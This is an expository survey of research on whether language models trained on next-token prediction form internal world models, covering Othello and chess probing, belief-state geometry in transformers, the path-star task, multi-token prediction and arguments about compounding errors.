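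If the model marks a disc as "mine", the disc is black on Black's turn and white on White's. To name the colour, a probe has to combine whose disc it is with whose turn it is, which a nonlinear probe can do but a weighted sum can't. The model doesn't need the colours, because the same rules apply to both players and the game records don't include colours.

This finding made it much harder to argue that the probe, rather than the model, was computing the board. A linear probe only takes a weighted sum, which can't follow a series of captures, so the model must have computed their effects. The finding also showed that a failed probe is weak evidence that a model lacks the information, since Li and colleagues' linear probes had failed only because they were trained on the categories a human player would use. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions".

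A linear code also makes editing easier. Each probe gives a direction in the space of activations, and to change a square, researchers add a multiple of that direction:

x′ = x + αp

Here p is the direction for, say, "mine" on E6, and α sets the size of the change. Adding the vector at every layer cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, about as well as the earlier method did. In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin (2024) rebuilt the linear probes and also got nearly perfect edits. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and report that all of them learned the board layout and represented it in similar ways.

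Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, the model often computed the right moves in an earlier layer than the one where it finished computing the board. It may have been using shortcuts, since most empty squares are legal moves late in the game. But editing the board still changed its predictions in these positions, reducing the errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The model apparently uses the board as well as other ways to find legal moves.

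### A bag of local rules

In 2024, participants in a research training programme that Nanda ran tried to find out how Othello-GPT computes the board. Their interim report, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (jylin04, 2024), argues that the model seems to use many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board, and probably doesn't use one general procedure for captures.

One neuron, for example, roughly follows this rule: if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs". A player who moves to A4 often captures the discs next to it, so this is a good guess, but it is sometimes wrong and later layers have to correct it. The rule doesn't apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. The group also found 610 neurons that detect, almost without error, arrangements of discs that make one particular move legal. Othello has 1,036 such arrangements,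 and neurons in three of the layers cover about three-quarters of them. The group presents the bag of rules as its best guess and does not rule out that the model has also learned a general procedure.

This is the strongest deflationary reading of Othello-GPT, because it explains the model's success without assuming that it understands how captures work. It is also consistent with the result of the missing-opening test. A game that begins with D6 can contain the same captures along row 4 as a game that begins with C5, so a model that had learned a separate rule for each part of the board would pass. The test rules out memorization of whole games, but the model could still have memorized local situations.

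One reply is that a transformer of this size may not be able to do much better than a large collection of local checks. A person updates the board after each move. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need up to 60 layers to do this, one for each move, because each update depends on the one before. Othello-GPT has 8, so it has to work out the board from the whole list of moves in a few parallel steps, and local checks are a sensible way to do that. Even a general rule for captures would have to be applied at every square.

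The other reply is that the bag of rules is a theory of how the model computes the board, so it can be true only if the model does compute the board. The separate rules encode their results in the same way, and later layers use this encoding and researchers can edit it. That is enough for a world model, if the term means an internal state that matches the true state of the board and guides predictions.

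This evidence is not enough to show stability. If the model learned the rule for row 4 separately from the rule for row 5, it could be right about one and wrong about the other, and a mistake in a rare position would barely affect log loss. Such a patchwork of separately learned rules is the concern behind the stability claim, and a model trained on taxi routes through Manhattan later gave critics a clearer example. Othello-GPT's patchwork is very accurate, but its low error rate is evidence only about positions like those in random play.

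### Human games and a robot

Random games are unusually good training data because they cover the possibilities evenly and a computer can generate any number of them. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, reports that methods that worked on the random-game model gave poor results on an Othello model trained on games between people. Karvonen suspected that about 130,000 human games had been too few, and trained chess models on 16 million games.

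These models read each game one character at a time, in ordinary chess notation. The larger one has 50 million weights, and 99.8% of its moves were legal. A linear probe correctly classified 99.6% of squares as empty or holding one of twelve kinds of piece, compared with 74.7% on an untrained network.

Karvonen then erased a piece that the model was about to move from its internal board. On a board without that piece, 92% of the model's moves were legal with the edit, compared with only 40.5% without the edit. Most of the illegal moves made without the edit were attempts to move the missing piece. The edits were cruder than those in Othello and sometimes blurred the positions of other pieces.

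The chess model also represents the players' skill, which helps it predict moves because strong and weak players play differently. A linear probe could tell weak players from strong ones 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% on an untrained network. Karvonen made a "skill vector" from the difference between the model's activations in strong and weak players' games. In games that began with 20 random moves, adding this vector to the activations raised the model's win rate against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish from 16.7% to 43.2%. Karvonen attributes the lower rate to the model predicting weak players' moves after such an opening.

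As with the bird scientist and the conspiracy theorist, the output depends on whose behaviour the model is predicting. But more than 98% of the chess model's moves were still legal after the change in skill, so its play can get much better or worse without a change in its underlying picture of where the pieces are.

Jin and Rinard (2023) studied computer code instead of games in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*. They used Karel, a teaching language in which short programs steer a robot around a grid. Each of their 500,000 training examples showed five starting grids and the five resulting grids, followed by a program that turned each starting grid into its result. The examples never showed the grid partway through a program. After training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new problems.

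Researchers used probes to read the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle from the model's internal states as it wrote. A linear probe scored 63.2%, and two nonlinear probes scored 79.1% and 82.3%. These scores are much lower than those for the board games, and the gap between the linear and nonlinear probes again raises the worry that the nonlinear probes computed part of the answer themselves.

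Jin and Rinard tested this by changing the meanings of the commands so that, for example, `move` turned the robot and `turnRight` moved it forward. If the model's activations held only a list of commands, a new probe should learn to apply the altered meanings about as easily as the real ones. Probes trained on the altered meanings did worse, which suggests that the activations already reflected what the commands really do. This is a better control than an untrained network because it uses the trained model's activations. But it doesn't show that the model used the information to choose its next command, which the edits in Othello and chess did show for moves.

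The training examples also included inputs and outputs, so the setup is closer to learning from unit tests than to Bender and Koller's Java test. The examples showed what whole programs do, and the model seems to have learned something about what each step does.

### Which statistics shape the map?

Othello is so complicated that it is hard to tell which features of the data lead a model to represent the board. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute in Leipzig and elsewhere used a simpler world in *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026). A walker on a grid takes 20 random steps but has to finish at a set place. The model sees the first few steps and predicts the next one.

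Suppose the walker has to end where it began, and after 6 steps is two squares to the right of its starting point. More of the possible routes back begin with a step left, so the probabilities are about 33% for left, 18% for right, and 24% each for up and down. The researchers could calculate these probabilities exactly, so they could distinguish any representation a model has of them from any representation it has of the walker's position and the time. Predicting the next step requires only the probabilities for that step, while the position and time also determine the probabilities of every later step.

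The transformers represented both, at different stages. After the attention mechanism, the activations closely followed the walker's position and the time. Later layers turned this map into probabilities for the next step. The map was nearly the same whether the walker had one possible destination or two, while the later layers differed more between versions of the task.

The attention mechanism makes the map by averaging the vectors for all the steps so far. The model represents left and right as opposite vectors, and does the same for up and down. Opposite steps cancel, so the average gives the walker's position divided by the number of steps.

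In one version, obstacles left the walker only two options, up and down, on three different squares. The next-step probabilities were the same on all three, so the model could have treated them as one square, but it still represented them differently. The researchers think this is because averaging the steps gives the position with very little computation, and discarding it would take extra computation.

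They also trained 60 recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a summary forward. These predicted just as well, and probes could find the position in their activations, but it was mixed with other information rather than laid out as a separate map. So equally good predictors can organize the same world differently, as the stability claim assumes. The data determine what a perfect predictor has to keep track of, and the architecture affects how clearly it represents that information. The study did not test whether any of these networks would work on walks unlike those in training.

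### From games to ordinary text

The results from game-trained models refute one general argument against language models, that a system trained only to predict the next token can learn nothing except which tokens tend to follow which. Othello-GPT learned to track a board that its training data never showed, and used it to predict moves. Anyone who says a model of ordinary text can't do the same needs a reason that doesn't also apply to Othello-GPT.

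Ordinary text, unlike a game record, is often wrong or incomplete. Othello-GPT also learned about 64 squares from 20 million games, whereas many people and places appear in only a few documents. However, Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that text contains extensive descriptions of actions and their consequences, which game records lack. Zhu also warns that researchers use "world model" to mean many different things. His own definition is broad and requires a model to capture only some aspects of its environment, so a language model could have a good model of chess and a poor one of plumbing.

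The methods carry over to other models, with one serious limitation. Researchers can edit the activations of any model they have access to, but to train a probe they need to know the right answers and have some idea of what to look for. In Othello, they knew the position of every disc but still looked for the wrong thing at first.

The game experiments are less informative about reference. A computer generated Othello-GPT's training games, so there was no physical board for its internal states to be about. The "world" was an abstract structure of squares and rules, and having the right relations may be enough to represent such a structure. The problem of duplicates remains for a particular city such as Paris.

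## From 2023: does good prediction require tracking hidden causes?

In March 2023, the day after GPT-4's release, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, explained to Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, why he thought that predicting text leads to understanding it. He asked Huang to imagine a detective novel with a complicated plot and many characters and clues (Alan D. Thompson's transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, 2023). On the last page, the detective gathers everyone and begins to announce the culprit's name, which is the next word to predict. Sutskever argued that a model can keep getting better at predicting such words only by understanding more of the book.

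NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023) quotes the general claim that a network trained to predict the next token learns "some representation of the process that produced the text". Sutskever went further in *Ilya Sutskever* (2023), telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that predicting the next token well means "you understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token".

This argument is intuitive but unproven. Someone who skipped the middle of the novel might still name the culprit by knowing that this author always picks the least likely suspect. Such tricks beat chance, so anyone making the argument needs to specify how accurate predictions must be before tricks can no longer produce them. Physicists who study prediction had already worked out what a perfect predictor must track.

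### A machine with two hidden states

Suppose a machine prints a stream of 0s and 1s and is always in one of two states, A or B, which an observer can't see. It prints 0 with probability 0.9 in state A and 0.2 in state B. After each digit, it switches states with probability 0.1. The observer knows these probabilities and initially considers A and B equally likely.

1. Before the first digit, the probability of a 0 is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55.
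2. The machine prints 0, which is more likely in state A. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it was in A is (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 / 0.55, or about 0.82.
3. The machine may since have switched, so the probability that it is now in A is 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1, or about 0.75.
4. The probability that the next digit is 0 is therefore 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2, or about 0.73.

If the first digit had been 1, the same steps would give A a probability of 0.11, then 0.19 after the possible switch, and the next 0 a probability of about 0.33. The observer's probabilities for the hidden states are called a belief state. Each new digit updates it:

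| Digits so far | Probability that the machine is now in A | Probability that the next digit is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| 0, 0 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| 0, 1 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| 1, 0 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| 1, 1 | 0.12 | 0.29 |

The order of the digits matters as well as their counts, because "0, 1" and "1, 0" lead to different predictions. Keeping track of the state also lowers the log loss. A predictor that ignores the past and always gives 0 a probability of 0.55 has an average loss of 0.69, while one that uses only the latest digit gets 0.61.

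### Causal states

In *Computational Mechanics* (2001), Cosma Shalizi and James Crutchfield develop an idea that Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced in 1989. They put two histories, u and v, in the same group if both leave an observer with the same expectations about everything that could follow:

u ~ v if and only if P(future | u) = P(future | v) for every possible future

They call each group a causal state. A predictor that treats two histories from different groups as interchangeable will eventually give a wrong probability after one of them, so an optimal predictor has to distinguish them. This is the exact form of Sutskever's argument. If two drafts of the detective novel are identical up to the ending except for one clue in chapter three that changes who did it, a perfect predictor has to respond to that clue.

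In the two-state machine, every difference in belief changes the probability of the next digit, so each belief state is also a causal state. There are infinitely many of them, although the machine has only two states. Predicting a process can therefore require keeping track of much more than generating it does.

Two histories can also give the same probabilities for the next token but different probabilities for the tokens after it. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a process that endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a coin toss between 0 and 1. An observer who joins partway through and sees "01" knows that the coin toss comes next. One who sees "10" can't tell whether the 0 was the coin toss or the start of a new cycle. Both observers think the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But if it is 0,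 the first observer knows that another 0 will follow, and the second knows that a 1 will.

A recurrent network has to tell "01" from "10" before the next digit arrives, because it carries only a summary forward and can't recover a distinction it has dropped. A transformer can look back at the earlier tokens through attention, so it could in principle wait until the distinction matters. Shai and colleagues say that this makes the theorem's implications for transformers much less obvious.

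A larger gap is that the theorem requires a predictor to separate histories with different futures, but not to group histories with the same future. A table like Block's that listed the right probabilities for every possible history would predict perfectly without grouping any of them. *Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025) describes causal states as the states of the optimal predictor that stores the least information. This is a reason to expect a model with limited capacity to find them, but only an experiment can show whether a trained model has done so.

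### The geometry of belief inside a transformer

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from processes whose hidden states they knew. The models had four layers, vectors of 64 numbers and a context window of ten tokens. One process, Mess3, resembles the machine above but has three hidden states and three letters. It stays in the same state nine times in ten and favours a different letter in each state.

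One can draw a belief about three states as a point in a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty about one state, and the centre for equal odds. Each new letter moves the point. When Shai and colleagues plotted the correct point for every sequence, they got a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. They then trained a linear probe to predict the correct belief state from the activation vector in the model's last layer, and plotted its output for every possible sequence.

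The plot closely resembled the fractal. The mean squared error was about 0.0004, which means a typical point was off by about 0.02 in a triangle whose coordinates run from 0 to 1. The pattern emerged gradually during training. A probe trained on 20% of the data did about as well on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the best probe put every point near the centre, so a linear probe can't produce this fractal from just any activations.

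Mess3 is still a weak test of whether a model tracks more than it needs for the next token. Different beliefs about Mess3 give different probabilities for the next letter, which the last layer has to encode anyway. The researchers' other process outputs two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. It is a better test because an observer can be in 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next bit.

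For this process, Shai and colleagues found the belief states when they combined the activations from all the layers, but not in the last layer or any other single layer. The distances between the model's representations closely matched the distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), and matched the differences between next-bit probabilities much less well (R² = 0.31). The transformer had therefore kept distinctions that it would need only later. Combining the layers gave the probe more numbers to work with, which could have improved the fit by itself. But the fit also improved as the model's loss fell, so training must have contributed.

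The study does not show that the model uses these representations, because the researchers didn't edit them as others had edited Othello-GPT's representation of the board. Perfect prediction also doesn't require this particular geometry. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the three-bit task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. The theorem therefore doesn't imply the linear layout, which is a finding about what training tends to produce.

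Keenan Pepper soon found the same geometry in recurrent networks. Shai and colleagues point out that the theory explains why models trained on board games represent the board. In Othello or chess, the position determines the probabilities of all later moves, so the belief state is the position. They suggest that in ordinary text the belief state would also include who is writing.

Nobody can yet check the theory on ordinary text in the same way. The experiments used at most five hidden states and three tokens, so the researchers could calculate every correct belief. Even for a board game, the full set of beliefs has more dimensions than the model's vectors, so a model could represent it only in compressed form. The theory does not predict which distinctions would be lost.

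### Different worlds, the same text

Shalizi and Crutchfield write that causality enters their theory of causal states "only in an extremely weak sense", since they require only that one kind of event regularly follows another. The process that produces this regularity may be impossible to identify from its output. Suppose state B of the two-state machine is really two states, B₁ and B₂, that print 0 equally often and are equally likely to lead back to A. No amount of output would distinguish this three-state machine from the two-state one. Shai and colleagues note that infinitely many hidden processes can generate the same sequences. A perfect predictor recovers what these processes have in common, but that isn't enough to identify which of them produced the data.

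The same is true of the detective novel. If the author privately decided that the detective had accused the wrong person but never let this affect a word of the book, no predictor could detect it. Nor could a predictor learn the truth about a subject if everyone who writes about it repeats the same mistake, because the truth then makes no difference to the text.

Sutskever calls text a "projection" of the world, which allows for lost information, but he thinks less is lost than it seems. His example is that text-only networks rate red as closer to orange than to blue. He says that visual information "slowly leaks in through text", and that images make such facts easier to learn but aren't necessary. This is a good answer for colours, which influence much of what people write, but it doesn't help with the duplicate planets that philosophers use to test theories of reference, because those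 planets would produce identical text.

### Distinctions that hardly affect the loss

A perfect predictor has to account for every distinction that affects the text, even one that rarely does, but for a real model the size of the effect matters. Suppose the novel is 100,000 tokens long and has six suspects. A model that doesn't use the clues and gives each suspect a probability of one in six has a loss of 1.79 on the culprit's name, while a model that has identified the culprit has a loss near zero. Averaged over the book, the difference is 0.000018 per token. The first model could get the same reduction in loss by making every token about 0.002% more probable.

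That understates the value of following the plot, since knowing that the butler is the culprit also helps predict how he behaves in chapter five. But a clue that matters only at the end has almost no effect on training. Shalizi and Crutchfield discuss the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that simpler predictors are usually less accurate. A model with limited capacity benefits from dropping a distinction that takes a lot of capacity to represent and rarely helps.

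This weakens Sutskever's argument but doesn't refute it. As a model's loss approaches the minimum, fewer easy improvements remain, so reducing it further depends more on the hard ones. Even so, a low average loss doesn't show which distinctions the model has learned. Those it hasn't learned may be rare in text but important to the user, such as whether two uncommon drugs are dangerous together.

### The path-star task

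A model may fail to learn a distinction in training even when learning it would greatly reduce the loss. Bachmann and Nagarajan showed this with a puzzle on a path-star graph, which has a central node with several arms, each a single chain of nodes. The model is given a list of the connections in random order, followed by the start (the centre) and the goal (the end of one arm), and has to write the path between them.

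For example, if the two arms are 7 → 12 → 40 → 63 and 7 → 31 → 88 → 5, and the goal is 5, the answer is 7, 31, 88, 5. Choosing between 12 and 31 at the first step seems to require looking ahead along both arms. Working backward from the goal is easier, because only 88 leads to 5 and only 31 leads to 88.

The trouble comes from teacher forcing, in which the model sees the correct earlier tokens during training:

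1. To predict 31, the model sees only the puzzle and the start, so it has to work out which arm leads to 5.
2. To predict 88, the model also sees that the correct path has reached 31. Only one connection leads out of 31, so it can copy 88 from the list without considering the goal.
3. It can predict 5 in the same way, by finding what follows 88.

Bachmann and Nagarajan call this kind of copying the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof but was watching its trainer for cues to stop. More training data wouldn't remove the shortcut, because copying gives the right answer for every node after the first.

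The shortcut also makes the first choice harder to learn. If the model had to work out the whole path for itself, predicting the later nodes correctly would help it learn parts of the method. Once it can copy those nodes, it can learn to trace a path backwards only from the first node, which comes out right only if every step of the tracing is right. If the method has five steps and the model could try ten operations at each, only one of the 100,000 combinations improves the prediction. This assumes that the model tries operations independently at each step. A model biased towards using the same operation at every step would have only ten combinations to test.

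The researchers tested GPT-Mini (a small transformer trained from scratch), a pretrained GPT-2 and Mamba, which isn't a transformer. They trained each model on 200,000 graphs and then tested it on new graphs of the same shape. To check their explanation, they also changed the training in two ways. In reversed training, the model writes the path from the goal back to the start, so every node is easy to find. In teacherless training, dummy tokens replace the correct earlier nodes, so the model has nothing to copy from.

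| Model | Training | 2 arms | 5 arms | 10 arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Mini | Standard | 49.8% | 19.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-Mini | Teacherless | 99.9% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-Mini | Reversed | 99.7% | 100% | 99.8% |
| GPT-2 Large | Standard | 48.9% | 19.4% | 10.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | Teacherless | 99.9% | 99.0% | 97.8% |
| GPT-2 Large | Reversed | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Mamba | Standard | 48.5% | 20.2% | 9.3% |
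| Mamba | Teacherless | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mamba | Reversed | 98.5% | 99.1% | 99.5% |

The percentages are the share of new graphs the models solved, for paths of five nodes including the start. With standard training, the models did about as well as picking an arm at random. They fit their training examples perfectly, so they had presumably memorized the first step of each.

Further tests support the explanation. When the researchers started a model on a randomly chosen arm, it followed that arm to the end at least 95% of the time, whether or not the goal was there. When they gave GPT-Mini the correct first node, it completed even 40-node paths almost perfectly. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) warns that a badly learned early token can cause a cascade of errors, but here the model chooses the wrong arm at the start and then follows it with few further errors.

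The experiment shows that training on prediction can fail to produce a model that tracks something, even when a perfect predictor would track it. The result is narrower than the paper's title, *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, might suggest. Bachmann and Nagarajan did not test larger models such as Llama 2, and they say it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text. They conjecture, but do not test, that it also affects learning from stories with a twist. Once the author has revealed that a traitor was a double agent, the ending is easy to predict, so it may teach a model little about how the author planned the betrayal.

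### Remedies and multi-token prediction

Reversing the answer works almost perfectly, but someone has to know which order is easier. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest the more general method of training the model on examples that include the reasoning before the answer. The model could then trace the path backwards in its written reasoning and copy it in forward order as the answer. They doubt this would be as simple for stories, where nobody has written down the right intermediate steps.

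Teacherless training doesn't require such knowledge, but it is harder to get working. Even GPT-2 Large scored 0% with this method when the arms were 20 nodes long. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) also reports that the method did not work consistently, though it treats the successes as further evidence that teacher forcing is the problem.

Teacherless training is an extreme form of multi-token prediction, which penalizes a model for its predictions of several future tokens at once. For two tokens, the penalty at position t is:

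loss = −log P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁ … xₜ) − log P(xₜ₊₂ | x₁ … xₜ)

In the second term, the model has to predict xₜ₊₂ without seeing xₜ₊₁. At the start of the example path, it would have to predict 88 before seeing 31, so it couldn't copy 88 by looking up what follows 31.

Wyatt, Joshi and Salim (2025), in *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation*, trace the popularity of predicting several future tokens at once to a 2020 model called ProphetNet. In 2024, Fabian Gloeckle and colleagues applied the approach to large language models by adding a separate output for each future token to a shared transformer. A model that predicts each future token separately might mix "New York" and "Los Angeles" into "New Angeles", but after training the model can avoid this by writing one token at a time.

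Wyatt and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers could predict two or three tokens ahead from the middle layers of GPT-J, a six-billion-weight language model trained in the ordinary way to predict the next token. Training a model to predict several tokens at once more strongly favors representing later tokens.

The stronger incentive can teach a model false things. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, trained a very simple model on two routes, A → C → E and B → D → E. With next-token training, the model learned only the connections it had seen, but with two-token training it also strengthened a connection from A to D, which doesn't exist. This happened because the model had to predict from A that E would come two steps later, and D leads to E just as C does. Zhong and colleagues call these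 illegal shortcuts "structural hallucinations".

They also trained transformers to find routes through 100-node graphs, and measured how similar the models' internal states were when two routes had the same goal and the same next position. Both routes should continue in nearly the same way from there, so a model that grouped histories by their futures would have similar states for them. On random graphs, the similarity was 0.29 with next-token training and 0.44 when the model predicted four tokens at once, where 1 means the states point in the same direction. The models found the right route about 97% of the time, so the low figure for next-token training fits the gap in the theorem, which is that a model can predict well while keeping apart histories it could have grouped.

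Multi-token training also made internal states more similar when they shared only a later token. On random graphs, when two routes led to the same node two steps later but through different next nodes, the similarity rose from 0.05 with next-token training to 0.23 with two-token training. An optimal predictor has to distinguish such histories, because their next tokens differ. Zhong and colleagues therefore add one penalty when the model's forecast of its own later internal state doesn't match the state it reaches, and another when the forecast doesn't match the vector for the correct future token. With four-token prediction on random graphs, this raised the similarity for routes with the same goal and next position only slightly, from 0.44 to 0.46. They report that it also reduced the illegal shortcuts. The first penalty trains the forecast to match the model's own later states, which could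 be wrong about the graph.

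## From 2023: do errors pile up as a model writes?

A language model writes by continuing its own text, so a mistake becomes part of the context for everything that follows. This is why people worry that errors accumulate in long outputs. In 2023, Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, expressed this worry as a formula that both sides of the argument still cite.

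### LeCun's formula

LeCun pictures all possible token sequences as a branching tree, with the correct answers forming a smaller tree inside it. Let e be the probability that any given token takes the answer out of the smaller tree. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.001, a 1,000-token answer is correct with probability 0.37, and a 10,000-token answer with probability 0.00005. Training can make e smaller, but for any fixed e above zero, the probability still falls towards zero as answers get longer. In his Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) called such models "doomed" and the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)", and recommended a different architecture.

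The algebra is right, so the dispute is about the assumptions. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes a version of the slide that adds "assuming independence of errors". *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun called this a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. Fridman had asked whether a model's training might pull it back towards the truth.

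A more general formula needs no independence at all. Let eₜ be the probability that token t leaves the tree of correct answers, given that the answer was still inside it. Then, by the chain rule,

P(correct) = (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) … (1 − eₙ)

This is exact, but it gives LeCun's result only if the risk stays above some fixed level as the answer goes on. If the risk shrinks fast enough, the product levels off above zero. For example, if eₜ = 1/(t + 1)², the chance of a correct answer is 75% after one token and never falls below 50%. Some tasks concentrate the risk early. In the path-star task, models picked the wrong arm at the first step and made few errors after that.

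The value of e also depends on what counts as leaving the tree. Suppose a model writes a wrong line, then notices and corrects it. If the finished answer counts as correct, the wrong line never left the tree, because a correct continuation was still possible. So e can be much smaller than the model's rate of mistakes, and an estimate of that rate can't be used as an estimate of e.

### Relaxing the assumptions

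Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three assumptions behind the formula: every token carries the same risk, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from them. The table shows how changing one of these assumptions affects the probability of a good answer. In every row except the second, the average token still has a 0.001 chance of starting a harmful error.

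| Assumption | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun's formula | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| Errors matter in only 5% of tokens | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| All errors fall in 5% of tokens, which fail at a rate of 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.00004 |
| All errors fall in one answer in ten | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| The model repairs errors with probability 0.05 at each step | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The second row is close to a proposal by Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*. They divide an answer's n tokens into k key tokens, such as factual claims and logical operators, and a remainder that grammar and context make easy to predict:

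P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

They cite a measurement that only about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context. But the key tokens are the difficult ones, and if the errors are concentrated there, as in the third row, separating them from the other tokens doesn't make the answer any more likely to be correct.

Arbuzov and colleagues therefore also need k to grow more slowly than the text. If a long answer depends on a fixed number of decisions, its reliability stops falling once the model has made them. That is plausible for some tasks, such as a long essay defending one thesis, but less so for a long calculation. It is still a hypothesis, and it is hard to reconcile with their description of the share of key tokens as small and stable. If the share is stable, k grows in proportion to n and the decay is still exponential. They describe their model as a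 synthesis of other people's findings, which nobody has yet fitted to measurements on a single benchmark.

They also argue from majority voting. In one study, researchers sampled several chains of reasoning for each problem and took the most common answer, which raised accuracy on a set of school maths problems by 17.9 percentage points. Such a gain is possible even with uniform errors, though Arbuzov and colleagues think otherwise. Suppose LeCun's formula holds and each chain has a 37% chance of being right. Out of 40 chains, about 15 will reach the right answer. If the other 25 are spread across many different wrong answers, the right answer wins the vote. Majority voting is therefore compatible with exponential decay in each chain, but it also shows that a simple procedure around the model can overcome some of that decay. It fails when the chains share the same mistake, for example because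 the model lacks a fact.

The fourth row of the table drops the assumption that errors are independent. Perhaps a model either understands a question or doesn't, so it makes ten times the average number of errors in one answer out of ten and none in the rest. Long answers are then more reliable than they would be if errors were independent and occurred at the same average rate.

The last row comes from the kind of model that Miranda proposes, in which the text is always either on course or off course. If it goes off course with probability e at each step and returns with probability r, the share of time it spends off course settles at

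e / (e + r) = 0.001 / 0.051 ≈ 0.02

This takes only about 100 steps, and greater length makes no further difference. So even a weak tendency to repair errors changes the conclusion. But the row also measures something different. It gives the chance that the text is on course at the end, while the chance that 1,000 tokens contain no mistakes is still 37%. Being on course at the end is enough for someone who needs only a final answer, but not for someone whose program deleted the wrong files before it recovered.

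Miranda suggests fitting both models to the success rates of systems that write mathematical proofs with a proof checker, a program that rejects invalid steps, but he reports no results. He argues that if the model with repair fits better, the relevant comparison is between language models with and without a checker, not between language models and some other architecture.

### The learner that leaves the expert's path

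Researchers had studied the same problem in robots and self-driving cars. In behaviour cloning, a model learns to predict an expert's next action from records of what the expert did in various situations. Next-token prediction is a special case, with human writers as the expert and tokens as the actions. A car trained this way that steers slightly wrong may end up near the edge of the road, where the expert never drove, so the records don't show what to do there.

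In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell put a limit on the damage. Suppose the learner disagrees with the expert on a fraction L of the steps along the expert's own path. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, state the resulting bound, up to a constant factor, as

loss of performance ≤ R × H × L

Here H is the number of steps and R is the highest total score. If every step can earn one point, R equals H and the bound grows with H², because a longer task has more steps at which the learner can go wrong and more steps left to spoil afterwards. For example, if the learner goes wrong for good with probability 0.001 at each step, it spoils about 5 steps of a 100-step task on average, but about 19 steps of a 200-step task. Ross and Bagnell showed that the loss does grow with H² on some tasks.

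The bound is weaker than LeCun's claim, because it limits how much error can accumulate but doesn't show that this much accumulates in language. It also suggests a remedy, an algorithm called DAgger, in which the learner acts and an expert then says what to do in the situations the learner reached. The equivalent for a language model would be examples of how to recover from mistakes. Ordinary text contains some, since people write "no, wait" and publish corrections. Reinforcement learning adds others, because it trains a model on its own answers.

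### A bound that does not grow with length

Foster and colleagues found that much of the apparent penalty for longer sequences came from how earlier researchers measured error. Counting disagreements step by step ignores how they combine over a sequence. Log loss accounts for this because its total reflects the probability of the whole document.

Their result uses the Hellinger distance, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For distributions P and Q over whole sequences,

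D²(P, Q) = Σ (√P(x) − √Q(x))², summed over all sequences x

D² is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if no sequence is possible under both. Suppose writers choose "mat" 60% of the time and "sofa" 40%, while a model gives each 50%. For this one choice, D² is about 0.01. For a text with 100 independent choices, each with these same probabilities, D² is about 0.80. Small errors per token can therefore add up to a large difference between the distributions over whole texts.

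Foster and colleagues show that training can prevent this. Suppose the training procedure picks the predictor with the lowest log loss from a set of |Π| candidates, after seeing n sequences. If the true distribution is one of the candidates, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

D²(model, truth) ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ) / n

The length of the sequences doesn't appear. Longer texts give a model more chances to go wrong, as in the last example, but they also make a wrong model easier to detect, which makes up for the extra chances. A single choice between "mat" and "sofa" is poor evidence against the 50/50 model, while a document with 100 such choices is much better evidence.

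For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, they also prove that

loss of performance ≤ 4R × D²(model, truth)

The main step in the proof is that the learner and the expert are on the same path until they first disagree. The probability that they ever disagree is therefore the same whether one follows the expert or the learner, so the learner is no more likely to make an error on its own path than on the expert's path, where it was trained.

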